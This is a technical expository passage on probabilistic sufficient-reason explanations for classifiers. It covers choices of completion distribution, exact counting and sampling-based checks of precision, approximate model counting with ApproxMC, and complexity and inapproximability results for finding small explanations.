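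Reasons checked only against the rows of a dataset can also contradict each other. In another of their examples, a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both reasons can hold on every row of a dataset that lacks a platypus, which milks its young and lays eggs. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) proposes choosing the reasons for a whole dataset together so that they don't contradict each other. With δ below 1, such a contradiction is less surprising because the platypus can be one of the tolerated failures.

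### Staying close to the input

The last option is to keep most features as they are and change a few. Koriche and colleagues define a family of distributions for yes-or-no features, controlled by a number σ ≥ 0. Writing *h(z, v)* for the number of features on which *z* differs from the original input *v*, the probability of *z* is

*D(z)* = e^(−σ·*h(z, v)*) / (1 + e^(−σ))^*d*,

where *d* is the number of features. Each changed feature multiplies the probability by e^(−σ). The formula splits into one factor per feature, so each feature independently keeps its value with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−σ)). At σ = 0 this is one half, which gives the uniform distribution. At σ = 1 about 27% of the free features change, and at σ = 1.75 about 15%. Koriche and colleagues also derive error bounds that depend on σ.

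Such completions test whether the decision is stable for cases much like this one. But as σ grows, the completions converge on the original input, so the precision of every set, including the empty set, approaches 1. In the bank example, a steady income stays steady with probability 0.953 at σ = 3, so both {contract} and the empty set pass at δ = 0.95.

The distribution is centred on the input, so it also changes from one applicant to the next. For example, a second applicant might have a permanent contract but no steady income, and be declined. At σ = 3, this applicant remains without steady income with probability 0.953, so {contract} is a 0.95-sufficient reason for this decision too. The bank could then tell one applicant "approved because of your contract" and another "declined because of your contract". This cannot happen under a single shared distribution for any δ above one half, because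 each decision would need a probability above one half over the same completions.

In experiments on neural networks, Koriche and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 1.75 and measured the failure rate of short weighted-sum explanations. On census data, the rate fell by a factor of about three. They attribute the improvement to a neighbourhood that is easier to describe with five weights, though some of it must come from changing fewer features. On COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, the rate did not fall steadily. The COMPAS network had by far the highest error of the 16 they trained, and they suggest that it had little local structure to capture.

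Completions close to the original instance can still be unrealistic, because the features change independently. Koriche and colleagues split each numerical attribute into four ranges with a yes-or-no indicator for each, and exactly one indicator should be on. At σ = 1, this holds for a given free attribute in only about 40% of completions. With eight such attributes free, all eight are valid in about one completion in 1,500. They leave working with whole attributes and following the dependencies in the data to future work.

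### Testing the model everywhere or where it is used

Researchers disagree about whether completions should respect the correlations in the data. The debate began over methods that score each feature's contribution to an output, the best known of which is SHAP. According to *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), SHAP's creators recommend breaking the correlations if an explanation should be "true to the model" and keeping them if it should be "true to the data". They prefer the first approach for most applications, and the paper attributes this preference to a model-centred outlook.

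The bank example illustrates the case for breaking the ties between features, since the contract counts as a reason only under the joint distribution. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) reports a causal version of the argument, that removing a feature is an intervention and should cut its ties to the remaining features. Testing across the whole input space also protects against a change in the population. If employers began giving permanent contracts to people with irregular earnings, and only 80% of contract holders had a steady income, the precision of {contract} would fall from 0.97 to 0.80 without any change to the classifier.

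Yu and colleagues object that formal methods check combinations of feature values that can never appear in practice, which makes explanations needlessly long. For example, no loan applicant is an unmarried husband, so an error on such an application harms no one. Most readers will also take "95%" to mean 95% of people like them, which is correct only if the completions resemble real people.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) concludes that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. This seems right, but data-based precision is harder to obtain than uniform precision, because it requires not only the classifier but also a good estimate of the joint distribution, which nobody knows exactly. Someone who has the data can compute both. A set that passes under both avoids either objection, while one that passes only under the joint distribution may, like {contract},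 be precise only because of a correlation that the classifier never uses.

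## Checking whether a given set meets the threshold

Once the classifier, the threshold δ and the completion distribution are fixed, checking a proposed set of features means finding out whether its precision is at least δ. Algorithms that search for small sets repeat this check many times, so its running time matters. For some classifiers, a program can compute the precision exactly by counting completions. For others, it can estimate the precision, either by running the classifier on random completions or by counting approximately with a logic solver. Below, all completions are equally likely unless stated otherwise.

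### Counting leaf by leaf in a decision tree

A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the decision. Every completion ends in exactly one leaf, so a program can count the completions that reach each leaf, add up the counts for leaves with the original decision, and divide by the total number of completions.

The count for a leaf is a product with one factor per feature. A fixed feature contributes 1 if the path to the leaf allows its value and 0 otherwise. A free feature contributes the number of values that the path allows, which is all of them if the path never tests that feature.

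*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with three features. The first two take values from 1 to 4, and the third is 1 or 2. The decision tree classifies the input (4, 4, 2) as positive. The table lists the tree's five leaves and the number of completions that reach each one.

| Path to the leaf | Decision | Nothing fixed | {3} fixed | {1, 3} fixed |
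|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | negative | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ ≠ 1 | positive | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| x₁ ≠ 1, x₂ = 1 | positive | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| x₁ ≠ 1, x₂ ≠ 1, x₃ = 2 | positive | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| x₁ ≠ 1, x₂ ≠ 1, x₃ = 1 | negative | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | | 21/32 = 0.656 | 15/16 = 0.938 | 4/4 = 1 |

With only feature 3 fixed, for instance, the fourth path allows three values of feature 1, three of feature 2 and the one fixed value of feature 3, which makes 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 completions. The set {3} is sufficient at δ = 0.93 but not at δ = 0.95, and {1, 3} is a strict reason.

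The amount of computation grows only with the number of leaves and features. On trees with up to 3,261 nodes, a whole search made up of these checks took 0.01 seconds or less on average. The method also works when the features are independent but some values are more common than others. Each factor is then the total probability of the allowed values instead of their number. The method does not work when features depend on each other, because the probability of a path is no longer a simple product.

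### Other classifiers that allow fast counting

Counting stays fast for some more compact representations. An ordered binary decision diagram, or OBDD, resembles a decision tree over yes-or-no features, except that every path tests the features in the same order and branches can merge. The number of paths may be very large, but a program can work upwards from the leaves and compute the count for each node once. The same procedure works for the multi-valued version, the OMDD.

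A more general form is the d-DNNF, a circuit of AND and OR gates with two restrictions. The inputs of an AND gate never share a feature, so their counts multiply. The inputs of an OR gate are never true together, so their counts add, after an adjustment for features that appear in only some of them. One pass through the circuit gives the total. The hard part is converting a classifier into this form, since the circuit may be far larger than the original model.

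Naive Bayes classifiers need a different technique. Such a classifier gives each feature value a score for or against a class, adds up the scores and compares the total with a cut-off. Izza, Huang and colleagues give an example with four features that each take the value 1, 2 or 3, and a classifier that returns 1 when the sum is at least 8. A program can count the inputs that meet this condition without listing all 81, by recording how many ways there are to reach each running total. After two features there is one way to reach 2, two ways to reach 3, three to reach 4, two to reach 5 and one to reach 6. The program adds the third and fourth features in the same way and finds that 50 of the 81 inputs have a sum of at least 8. If feature 2 is fixed at 1 and feature 4 at 3, the other two must add up to at least 4, which 6 of their 9 combinations do, so the precision is 2/3.

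This takes *pseudo-polynomial* time, so the running time depends on the size of the numbers as well as how many there are. The scores have to be whole numbers, so the program scales and rounds them, and every extra decimal place makes the table of totals about ten times wider. Izza, Huang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with four decimals and a negligible loss with three. Without rounding, the number of distinct totals can double with each feature. This is why exact precision can be hard to compute even for a linear classifier, which is just a weighted sum, as Subercaseaux and colleagues note.

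When the completions are the rows of a dataset, the exact check is easy for every classifier because it takes only one pass over the matching rows.

### Why the exact check is hard for networks

An exact check is never much easier than counting. For a classifier with *m* yes-or-no features, the empty set's precision reaches δ when at least δ · 2ᵐ inputs receive the original decision. Someone who could check this for any δ could find the exact count in about *m* checks by trying one half, then a quarter or three quarters, and so on. Izza, Huang and colleagues use this argument to show that a fast algorithm for finding locally minimal sets at every threshold exists only if a fast counting algorithm does.

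Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the check is PP-hard for logical circuits and neural networks. A yes-or-no problem is in PP (probabilistic polynomial time) if some fast program that uses random numbers outputs "yes" with probability above one half exactly when "yes" is correct. A typical PP problem is to decide whether most candidates work, whereas an NP problem is to decide whether at least one does.

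The check is in PP. For δ = 0.75, a program can draw a random completion and output "yes" if the completion receives the original decision and an independent event with probability 2/3 also occurs. The probability of a "yes" is then two thirds of the precision, so it reaches one half exactly when the precision reaches 0.75. PP's definition requires the probability to exceed one half, which a slight increase in the event's probability ensures. "PP-hard" means that every problem in PP can be rewritten as such a check. The standard example is whether most inputs make a circuit return 1, which is essentially a check of the empty set at δ = 1/2. Networks can imitate circuits, so the check is at least as hard for networks.

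Running the random program a few thousand times can't always determine whether the set passes, because the definition sets no minimum for how far above one half the probability must be. With 100 free yes-or-no features, a single completion can decide the outcome while shifting the precision by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which no feasible number of runs can detect.

PP contains both NP and coNP, the class of the strict check, so in theory the relaxed requirement is harder to check exactly than the strict one. But Wäldchen and colleagues point out that the hardness comes entirely from sets whose precision is extremely close to δ, and that the choice of δ is somewhat arbitrary.

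### Estimating the precision by sampling

Without the need to resolve such cases, the check becomes simple. One draws *N* random completions, runs the classifier on each and takes the share that receive the original decision as the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits how far this estimate can be from the true precision:

Pr( |estimate − precision| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²*N*).

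Here ε is the estimation error one is prepared to accept. To keep the chance of a larger error at or below β, the right-hand side must be at most β. Taking logarithms gives −2ε²*N* ≤ ln(β/2), and therefore

*N* ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 completions.

The number of runs does not depend on the number of features or the size of the network, although each run takes longer on a larger network. The classifier can be a black box. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva use this estimate to explain random forests, which classify by a majority vote of many decision trees.

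| Estimation error ε | Error chance β | Completions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1,844,440 |

Increasing accuracy takes many more completions than increasing confidence. Reducing the chance of error from one in twenty to one in a million takes about four times as many completions, while one more decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many.

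The error chance β applies to a single check. Someone who checks 30 sets at β = 0.05 should expect one or two bad estimates in the worst case. Dividing β among the checks, so that each has an error chance of 0.05/30, keeps the chance of any bad estimate to at most 0.05. Each check then needs ln(1,200) / 0.0002, or 35,451 completions, less than twice as many as before. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva divide the error chance this way in their deletion algorithm, which makes one check per feature. Each check should use fresh completions, because a search that reuses the same ones can favour sets that happen to do well on them.

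### Estimates close to the threshold

Suppose δ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01. If the estimate is 0.97, the precision is between 0.96 and 0.98, so the set passes. If the estimate is 0.93, the precision is at most 0.94, so the set fails. If the estimate is 0.955, the precision is between 0.945 and 0.965, so the set could pass or fail.

More samples may settle whether the set meets the threshold, but halving ε takes four times as many, and no number will be enough if the precision is exactly 0.95. In the loan example with ten code fields, the exact precision of {guarantor} is 0.990045, so 18,445 completions are plenty at δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.99 the set passes by only 0.000045, and Hoeffding's formula gives about 900 million completions to confirm it. An exact calculation takes one line here because the structure of the classifier is known.

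A more practical solution is to decide in advance which mistake matters more. A bank that must not overstate the precision can require an estimate of at least δ + ε, here 0.96, before accepting a set. It will then reject some sets that meet the threshold, and the sets it accepts instead may be longer. Since only overestimates can now lead to a false claim, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1, and 14,979 completions are enough. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva instead accept a set as soon as the estimate reaches the threshold, which gives shorter explanations but guarantees a precision of only δ − ε.

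Wäldchen and colleagues build the undecided zone into the problem by choosing a gap γ and requiring a correct answer only for sets with precision of at least δ or below δ − γ. A program that draws 2 ln(3) / γ² completions, rounded up, and puts the cut-off halfway between δ − γ and δ is then right with probability at least 2/3. For γ = 0.02, that is 5,494 completions. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer can make the probability of error as small as required. Problems with such a program form the class BPP, which computer scientists regard as practically solvable. The gap therefore removes the hardness of checking one set, but finding a small set that passes is still difficult.

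### When no sampled completion fails

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every precision, so it requires more completions than necessary when the precision is near 1. If the true precision is 0.99, the estimate from 18,445 completions will usually be off by less than 0.0015, while the inequality only guarantees an error within 0.01. An exact binomial confidence interval, which standard statistics software can compute, is narrower when the precision is near 1.

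If the failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* sampled completions is (1 − *q*)^*N*, which is at most e^(−*qN*). This bound falls to 5% when *qN* = ln 20, or about 3. So after *N* completions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*N*. For 18,445 completions, this is about 1 in 6,000.

The bound shrinks as *N* grows but never reaches zero. With 100 free yes-or-no features there are about 10³⁰ completions, and if exactly one of them fails, 18,445 random draws will find it with a probability of around 10⁻²⁶. One failing completion is enough to show that a set isn't a strict reason, but sampling can't certify that a set is one unless there are few enough completions to try them all. For example, 14 free yes-or-no features have 16,384 completions, so trying every one takes less work than drawing 18,445 samples and gives the exact precision.

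In practice, the relaxed check is easier to run than the strict one, even though the strict check is in the lower complexity class. On the digit network with about 230,000 neurons described earlier, hundreds of strict checks per image timed out. A relaxed check of the same network at δ = 0.95 takes about 18,000 runs of the classifier, and each run is a routine calculation even for much larger networks.

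### Counting approximately with a SAT solver

Sampling treats the classifier as a black box. If the classifier's internal structure is available as a logical formula, a solver can search directly for rare completions, which sampling can't do. *Model counting* means counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. To compute the precision of a set, one counts the solutions of a formula that is true when the input agrees with the set and receives the original decision, then divides by the number of completions. Exact counting is usually infeasible for networks, even small ones, but approximate counters with guarantees exist.

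The best known is ApproxMC, which Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi introduced in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013). It divides the solutions at random into many groups, counts those in one group and multiplies by the number of groups. It forms the groups with random XOR constraints. Each constraint applies to a random subset of the variables, and a coin flip decides whether the number of 1s among them must be odd or even. Any given assignment satisfies such a constraint with probability one half. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) states that these events are independent for any two different assignments. This independence keeps the groups close to equal in size, so each new constraint removes about half of the remaining solutions.

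After each step, ApproxMC uses a SAT solver, a program that finds an assignment satisfying a formula or proves that none exists. The solver lists the remaining solutions and stops if it finds more than a set limit. Suppose a formula has a million solutions and the limit is 72. After 13 constraints, about 122 solutions remain, which is too many. After 14, about 61 remain. If the solver finds 58, the estimate is 58 × 2¹⁴, or 950,272. ApproxMC repeats the procedure with new constraints and returns the median estimate.

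Except with probability β, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + *r* of the true count, where *r* is the relative tolerance. These two values determine the limit and the number of repetitions. The formulas in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (2023) give a limit of about 72 for *r* = 0.8 and 67 repetitions for β = 0.2. For *r* = 0.01 and β = 0.05, they give a limit of about 101,000 and 101 repetitions, so the solver may have to find about ten million solutions. Sampling reaches a similar accuracy with 18,445 runs of the classifier.

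### Writing a network as a formula

ApproxMC needs a formula of manageable size, which is hard to get from ordinary networks with real-valued weights. Researchers have therefore mostly used *binarized* networks, whose weights and neuron outputs are all −1 or +1. Suppose a neuron has weights +1, −1 and +1 and outputs +1 when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 0.4. The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the neuron outputs +1 when the sum is 1 or 3, which means at least two of the conditions "x₁ = +1", "x₂ = −1" and "x₃ = +1" hold. Every neuron can be written this way, as "at least *k* of these conditions hold", and standard methods translate such statements into the clauses that SAT solvers accept.

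Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, encoded networks with three internal blocks and about 25 neurons per layer. Even at this size, the formulas had 21,000 to 75,000 variables and 80,000 to 290,000 clauses. Most of the variables describe the inside of the network, and the input determines their values, so the XOR constraints need only involve the input variables. This keeps the constraints shorter, and shorter constraints slow the solver down less. Boreale and Gorla (2019), in *Approximate Model Counting, Sparse XOR Constraints and Minimum Distance*, describe constraint length as crucial to whether the method works. Later versions of ApproxMC make fewer solver calls and use a preprocessor that shortens the constraints.

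Narodytska and colleagues audited explanations from Anchors using ApproxMC with its default values, *r* = 0.8 and β = 0.2. ApproxMC's guarantee at these values is of little use for checking a threshold, since the true precision could be 0.53 when the estimate is 0.95. They rely instead on earlier tests, in which the observed error was 0.037. With an error of that size, they can detect large overstatements of precision but can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.97.

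### When counting is better than sampling

Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva call the multiplicative guarantee stronger than the additive one, but the difference is slight for precisions near 1, because a factor of 1.01 around 0.95 is almost the same as a margin of 0.01. Counting the failing completions instead of the agreeing ones gives a larger advantage. If one completion in a trillion fails, sampling would need about three trillion draws without a failure to establish a rate that low, whereas ApproxMC can estimate it to within a factor of 1.8 at the default tolerance. If there are fewer failures than the limit, the solver lists them all and the count is exact. A count of zero then proves that the set is a strict reason, but this proof takes the solver as much work as any other strict check, so it can also time out.

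Counting also helps when only some inputs are possible. The simplest way to sample under constraints is to draw completions freely and discard those that violate the constraints. If one in a million satisfies them, getting 18,445 usable completions takes about 18 billion draws. With a counter, we can add the constraints to the formula instead. Narodytska and colleagues did this to restrict the check to inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the free features. The precision is then the ratio of two counts, one with the original decision required and one without. Since both counts are estimates, their errors can compound. Sampling avoids this problem if valid completions can be drawn directly.

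The experiments support using sampling for ordinary thresholds. In preliminary tests, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva found that the two methods gave similar results for thresholds up to 0.97. They used sampling for random forests at δ = 0.95, and a complete explanation took less than seven seconds on average for each of 17 datasets. They used ApproxMC at δ = 0.99 for binarized networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. Average times ranged from 28 to 345 seconds, and 11 of 100 explanations hit a time limit on the slowest network. These results don't directly compare the methods' speed, because the classifiers differ. But a threshold of 0.99 doesn't seem to require a counter, because close to two million completions would give an error of 0.001 even by Hoeffding's conservative bound, and a network this small can process them quickly.

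## Judging how hard the smallest set is to find

Checking one set usually takes a few tens of thousands of runs of the classifier, which is practical. Finding the smallest set that passes is much harder because there are so many candidates. An image with 784 pixels has more than 10³⁹ sets of 20 pixels, too many for any computer to check. A search could skip most of them, as deletion does for strict reasons, but for most types of classifier, complexity theory rules out a fast search that always finds the smallest set, or even one close to it in size.

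### Guessing a set, then counting

Wäldchen and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a given input has a δ-sufficient reason with at most *k* features. They proved that for logical circuits this problem is NP^PP-complete for every δ with 1/2 ≤ δ < 1.

A problem is in NP^PP when a fast program can check the evidence for a "yes" with the help of a subroutine that solves PP problems instantly. Here the evidence is a set of *k* features, and the subroutine does the counting needed to determine whether the set's precision reaches δ. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be rewritten as an instance of it. Some forms of planning under uncertainty are also complete for this class.

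Finding a minimum strict reason also starts with a guess but involves no counting. This problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, which lies inside NP^PP by Toda's theorem. So in theory the relaxed problem is at least as hard as the strict one.

### From choosing values to choosing features

The hardness proof starts from E-MAJ-SAT, a standard NP^PP-complete problem. The problem is to decide, given a formula and a number *k*, whether some setting of the first *k* variables makes the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the remaining variables.

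In an explanation, each feature either keeps its original value or is left free, so we can't choose whether to set it to 0 or 1. To recover that choice, Wäldchen and colleagues give each of the *k* variables *u* a copy *v*, and set *u* = 0 and *v* = 1 in the original input. Fixing *u* then represents choosing 0, and fixing *v* represents choosing 1.

This only makes sense when the two copies are equal. The new function therefore returns the value of the formula if all pairs agree, and is equivalent to a fair coin flip if any pair disagrees. If *a* is the probability that all pairs agree, and *p* is the probability that the formula is true when they do, then

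share of completions that return 1 = 1/2 + (*p* − 1/2) · *a*.

As long as *a* is above zero, this share exceeds one half exactly when *p* does.

For the formula "*u* and (*r*₁ or *r*₂)" with *k* = 1, the answer to E-MAJ-SAT is "yes", because *u* = 1 makes the formula true for three of the four combinations of values of *r*₁ and *r*₂. The new function gives these results.

| Fixed | Chance that the copies agree | *p* | Share that return 1 |
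|---|---|---|---|
| neither copy | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7/16 |
| *u*, at 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| *v*, at 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| both | 0 | – | 1/2 |

Only fixing *v* raises the share above one half, and this choice corresponds to *u* = 1. Fixing both copies is useless because they then always disagree. Fixing neither is never better than fixing one, because *p* is then the average of its values for *u* = 0 and *u* = 1, and one of those values is at least as high as the average.

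The next step changes "more than one half" into "at least δ". Wäldchen and colleagues first require an extra fair random bit to be 1, which lowers the threshold from one half to one quarter. They then make the function also return 1 whenever an unrelated function of some new bits does, which happens with probability *q*. For δ = 0.95, *q* must be about 0.933, because 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.933 ≈ 0.95. The share of 1s can only change in small fixed steps, so *q* only needs to be accurate enough to separate two neighbouring values. With *d* variables, a number of new bits proportional to *d*² is enough. All the new bits are 1 in the original input, so the function returns 1 there and the share of 1s is the precision.

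The argument so far allows only the copies *u* and *v* to be fixed, but an explanation may fix any feature. The last step addresses this by giving each of these candidates a partner bit, which is 1 in the original input, and requiring that the candidate has its original value or its partner is 1. If an explanation fixes neither, this requirement fails in a quarter of completions. If it fixes neither for three candidates, the precision is at most (3/4)³, about 42%, which is below every δ the theorem covers.

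The explanation can fix at most as many variables as there are candidates, and it must use nearly all of these fixes on one member of each pair. Fixing the candidate includes it in the set, and fixing its partner leaves the candidate free. At most two fixes are left for other variables. The proof makes these useless by replacing each other variable with the XOR of three bits, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 unless all three are fixed. Any fast method for finding small δ-sufficient reasons would therefore also solve E-MAJ-SAT.

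### Allowing a gap

The search problem can also include the gap γ that makes a single check easy. A program must then answer "yes" if some set of at most *k* features has a precision of at least δ, and "no" if every such set is below δ − γ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. With δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.02, for example, the program must answer "no" only if no set of at most *k* features reaches 0.93.

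Sampling can now do the check, so the class drops from NP^PP to NP^BPP, in which a reliable randomised program tests the guessed set. Most complexity theorists believe that randomness adds no power here, which would make NP^BPP equal to NP. But finding the smallest set is still hard, even for a program that only has to get its size roughly right.

An approximation algorithm may return a set larger than the minimum, but only by up to a stated factor. Returning all *d* features is trivially within a factor of *d*. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a factor of *d*^(1−α) for any α above zero, even with the gap. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Nearly all computer scientists believe it is smaller than NP, though nobody has proved this.

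The proof encodes SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment makes a formula true, in a classifier. Suppose the formula has ten variables. The classifier takes eight input bits for each variable, 80 in all, and treats a variable as true when all eight of its bits are 1. It also takes a block of 10,000 other bits. It returns 1 if the formula is true or if every bit in the block is 1. The input to explain is all 1s.

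If some assignment makes the formula true, fix the bits of the variables it sets to true and free the other bits. A free group of eight bits is all 1s in only one of 256 completions, so every variable has its intended value in at least 1 − 10/256, or about 96%, of completions. At δ = 0.95, a set of at most 80 features is enough. If no assignment makes the formula true, only the block can produce a 1, and freeing one of its bits halves the precision, so the smallest set has 10,000 features. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 100 of the minimum could distinguish these two cases and so solve SAT. Longer blocks rule out larger factors.

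### What this means for 784 pixels

For *d* = 784, the factor *d*^(1−α) is 28 at α = 0.5 and about 400 at α = 0.1. With a factor of 28, an algorithm could return 560 pixels when the smallest explanation has 20. The theorem rules out even this weak guarantee for a fast algorithm that has to work on networks of every size. It concerns how the factor grows with *d*, so it doesn't strictly apply to a single value such as 784. But a fast tool that returns 60 pixels for an arbitrary network can't guarantee in general that 10 would not have been enough.

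The theorem is also about the worst case. Its proof relies on classifiers built around a hard formula, which are very different from a network trained to recognise digits. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that people regularly solve optimisation problems that are NP-hard in general. They still take the result as strong evidence that going beyond heuristics requires restricting the problem, for example to simpler classifiers. Subercaseaux and colleagues later did this with linear models.

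### Decision trees are still hard

Decision trees are a natural restriction because a program can compute precision exactly by counting leaf by leaf. This removes the PP part, so the yes-or-no question is in NP. For a table with 20 features, a program can check all 1,048,576 sets. Izza and colleagues left open whether a fast method exists for larger numbers of features, and Arenas and colleagues proved that none does unless P = NP.

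For minimum sets, this holds at every fixed δ. The proof builds on the known hardness of finding minimum strict reasons for trees. At δ = 0.95, for example, Arenas and colleagues add an unrelated test before a tree, which about 95% of completions pass. The combined tree returns 1 only if the completion passes the test and the original tree returns 1. Any set of the original tree's features has about 0.95 times its former precision, so it can reach 0.95 only if it was a strict reason for the original tree. They choose the input so that fixing features of the unrelated test never raises the pass rate. A rarely used extra branch corrects for rounding and ensures that the input receives a 1.

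Hardness is more surprising for subset-minimal sets, since one pass of deletions finds them at δ = 1. Below 1, we can infer little about smaller subsets from a failed deletion, as the three-bit example showed. Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal set when δ is part of the input, unless P = NP.

The core of Arenas and colleagues' proof is a problem about clauses, which are short "or" statements. Every variable starts at 1, and the problem is to decide whether some group of variables can be freed to take random values without lowering the expected number of true clauses. They show that this problem can encode the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph contains *k* points that are all joined to one another. Each point becomes a variable, and the freed variables represent the proposed clique.

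For a triangle and *k* = 3, there are nine clauses. Three have the form "not *x*", one for each point, and six have the form "*x* or not *y*", one for each ordered pair.

| Variables freed | True "not *x*" clauses | True "*x* or not *y*" clauses | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| one | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| two | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| three | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

Freeing one or two variables lowers the total, and freeing all three restores it. In general, freeing a clique of *s* points changes the total by *s*(*s* − *k*)/4, which is negative until *s* reaches *k*. Extra clauses add a penalty that rules out freeing two points that are not joined. So a suitable group exists exactly when the graph has a clique of *k* points.

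Arenas and colleagues turn this into a question about trees by building a tree whose precision is the expected number of true clauses divided by the number of clauses. In the triangle, the precision falls from 0.667 to 0.611 and then returns to 0.667. Deciding whether a set can be shrunk without losing precision is therefore NP-hard, and a further construction shows that a fast algorithm for finding subset-minimal sets would also decide this. The theorem does not prove that the problem is hard at one fixed threshold such as 0.95.

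### Easier trees and monotone models

Arenas and colleagues also found fast algorithms for two cases. The first depends on how many features the parts of a tree share. A tree's *split number* is the largest number of features that appear both below any one node and elsewhere in the tree. The bank's rule, "a guarantor, or a steady income and a clean record", has a tree that tests each feature once, so its split number is 0.

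If the split number is at most a constant *c*, a program can find a minimum set in polynomial time by working upwards from the leaves. At each node, it stores the best precision achievable in that part of the tree for every choice of shared features to fix and every size up to *k*. With *c* = 3 and *k* = 10, it stores at most 8 × 11 = 88 numbers per node. The table doubles in size with each additional shared feature, so the method is of little use for a large tree that tests the same few features in many branches.

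The other case is *monotone* classifiers, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the decision from 1 to 0. If such a classifier allows fast counting, a program can find a subset-minimal set in polynomial time by deleting features one at a time. For an input that receives a 1, removing a fixed 0 can't lower the precision, because fixing a feature at 0 never makes a decision of 1 more likely. Once only 1s remain, adding another 1 never lowers the precision, just as with strict reasons. So if any smaller subset has the required precision, deleting some single feature also leaves a set that has it. Finding a minimum set remains hard even for monotone trees, at least at δ = 1.

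For other trees, a SAT solver can often do the search. Arenas and colleagues write the question "is there a δ-sufficient reason with at most *k* features?" as a formula. At δ = 1, the formula has one variable for each feature, which records whether the set includes it, and one for each node, which records whether some completion reaches it. If a reachable node tests a feature outside the set, both its children are reachable; if the feature is in the set, only the child that matches the input is. The formula requires that no leaf with the wrong decision is reachable.

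When δ is below 1, the formula also has to count completions. The number that reach a leaf is either zero, when a fixed feature blocks the path, or a power of two. The formula adds these numbers in binary and compares the total with the required share. With counting, the formula's size is at most proportional to *n*²|*T*| + *nk* for *n* features and a tree with |*T*| nodes, compared with *nk* + |*T*| at δ = 1. With 784 features, 1,000 nodes and *k* = 20, these expressions come to about 615 million and 17,000. Arenas and colleagues nevertheless report solving practical instances this way, in tests on synthetic data and handwritten digits. For 784 features, a binary search over *k* finds the minimum in about ten runs of the solver.

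### Approximation for trees

Arenas and colleagues ended their paper with five open questions, one of which was whether their hardness results extend to approximation. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, answered it for minimum sets. For every ε above zero, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two kinds of tree with *n* features:

- trees in which some set of at most *n*^ε features has a precision of at least 1 − ε;
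- trees in which every set with a precision of at least ε has *n* − *n*^ε features or more.

For example, with ε = 0.25 and 10,000 features, ten features are enough for a precision of 0.75 in one kind of tree, while the other kind needs 9,990 features to reach even 0.25. Like the result for circuits, the theorem concerns growing *n*, not this particular size.

The SAT construction for circuits doesn't work for trees, because finding an input for which a tree returns 1 is easy. Kozachinskiy instead starts from a problem in which a clause counts as satisfied when exactly one of its variables is 1. Freeing a feature stands for setting a variable to 1. A clause with exactly one freed variable passes with probability 3/4, and any other clause with probability at most 5/8. This makes only a slight difference to the precision of the whole tree, so Kozachinskiy runs many independent copies of the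 tree and compares the share that return 1 with a cut-off. As in the circuit proof, a long block of extra features then turns the difference in precision into a difference in the size of the smallest set.

The repeated copies make the final tree somewhat larger than polynomial, so the theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It assumes that no algorithm solves SAT in quasi-polynomial time, which includes running times such as *n*^(log *n*).

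Kozachinskiy's theorem does not address the other four questions. Two of these are whether subset-minimal sets are hard to find at a fixed δ and whether minimum sets for monotone trees are hard to find at every fixed δ. The other two are how the difficulty depends on the size of small explanations and whether the split-number method extends to decision diagrams.

### Completions taken from a dataset

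The exact check is also easy when completions come from the rows of a dataset, but the search can still be hard. Bassan and colleagues prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for a single input to a neural network or a tree ensemble such as a random forest.

Their proof needs only one data row, of all 0s, and an input of all 1s. Free features take their values from the row, so each set of fixed features has a single completion, with 1s for the fixed features and 0s elsewhere, and choosing a set is the same as choosing an input. The classifier returns 1 if a given formula is true or if all features are 1. The next step is to check that the formula is false when every variable is 1, and then to find a subset-minimal set at δ = 1. If that set leaves any feature free, its completion makes the formula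 true; otherwise, the formula has no solution.

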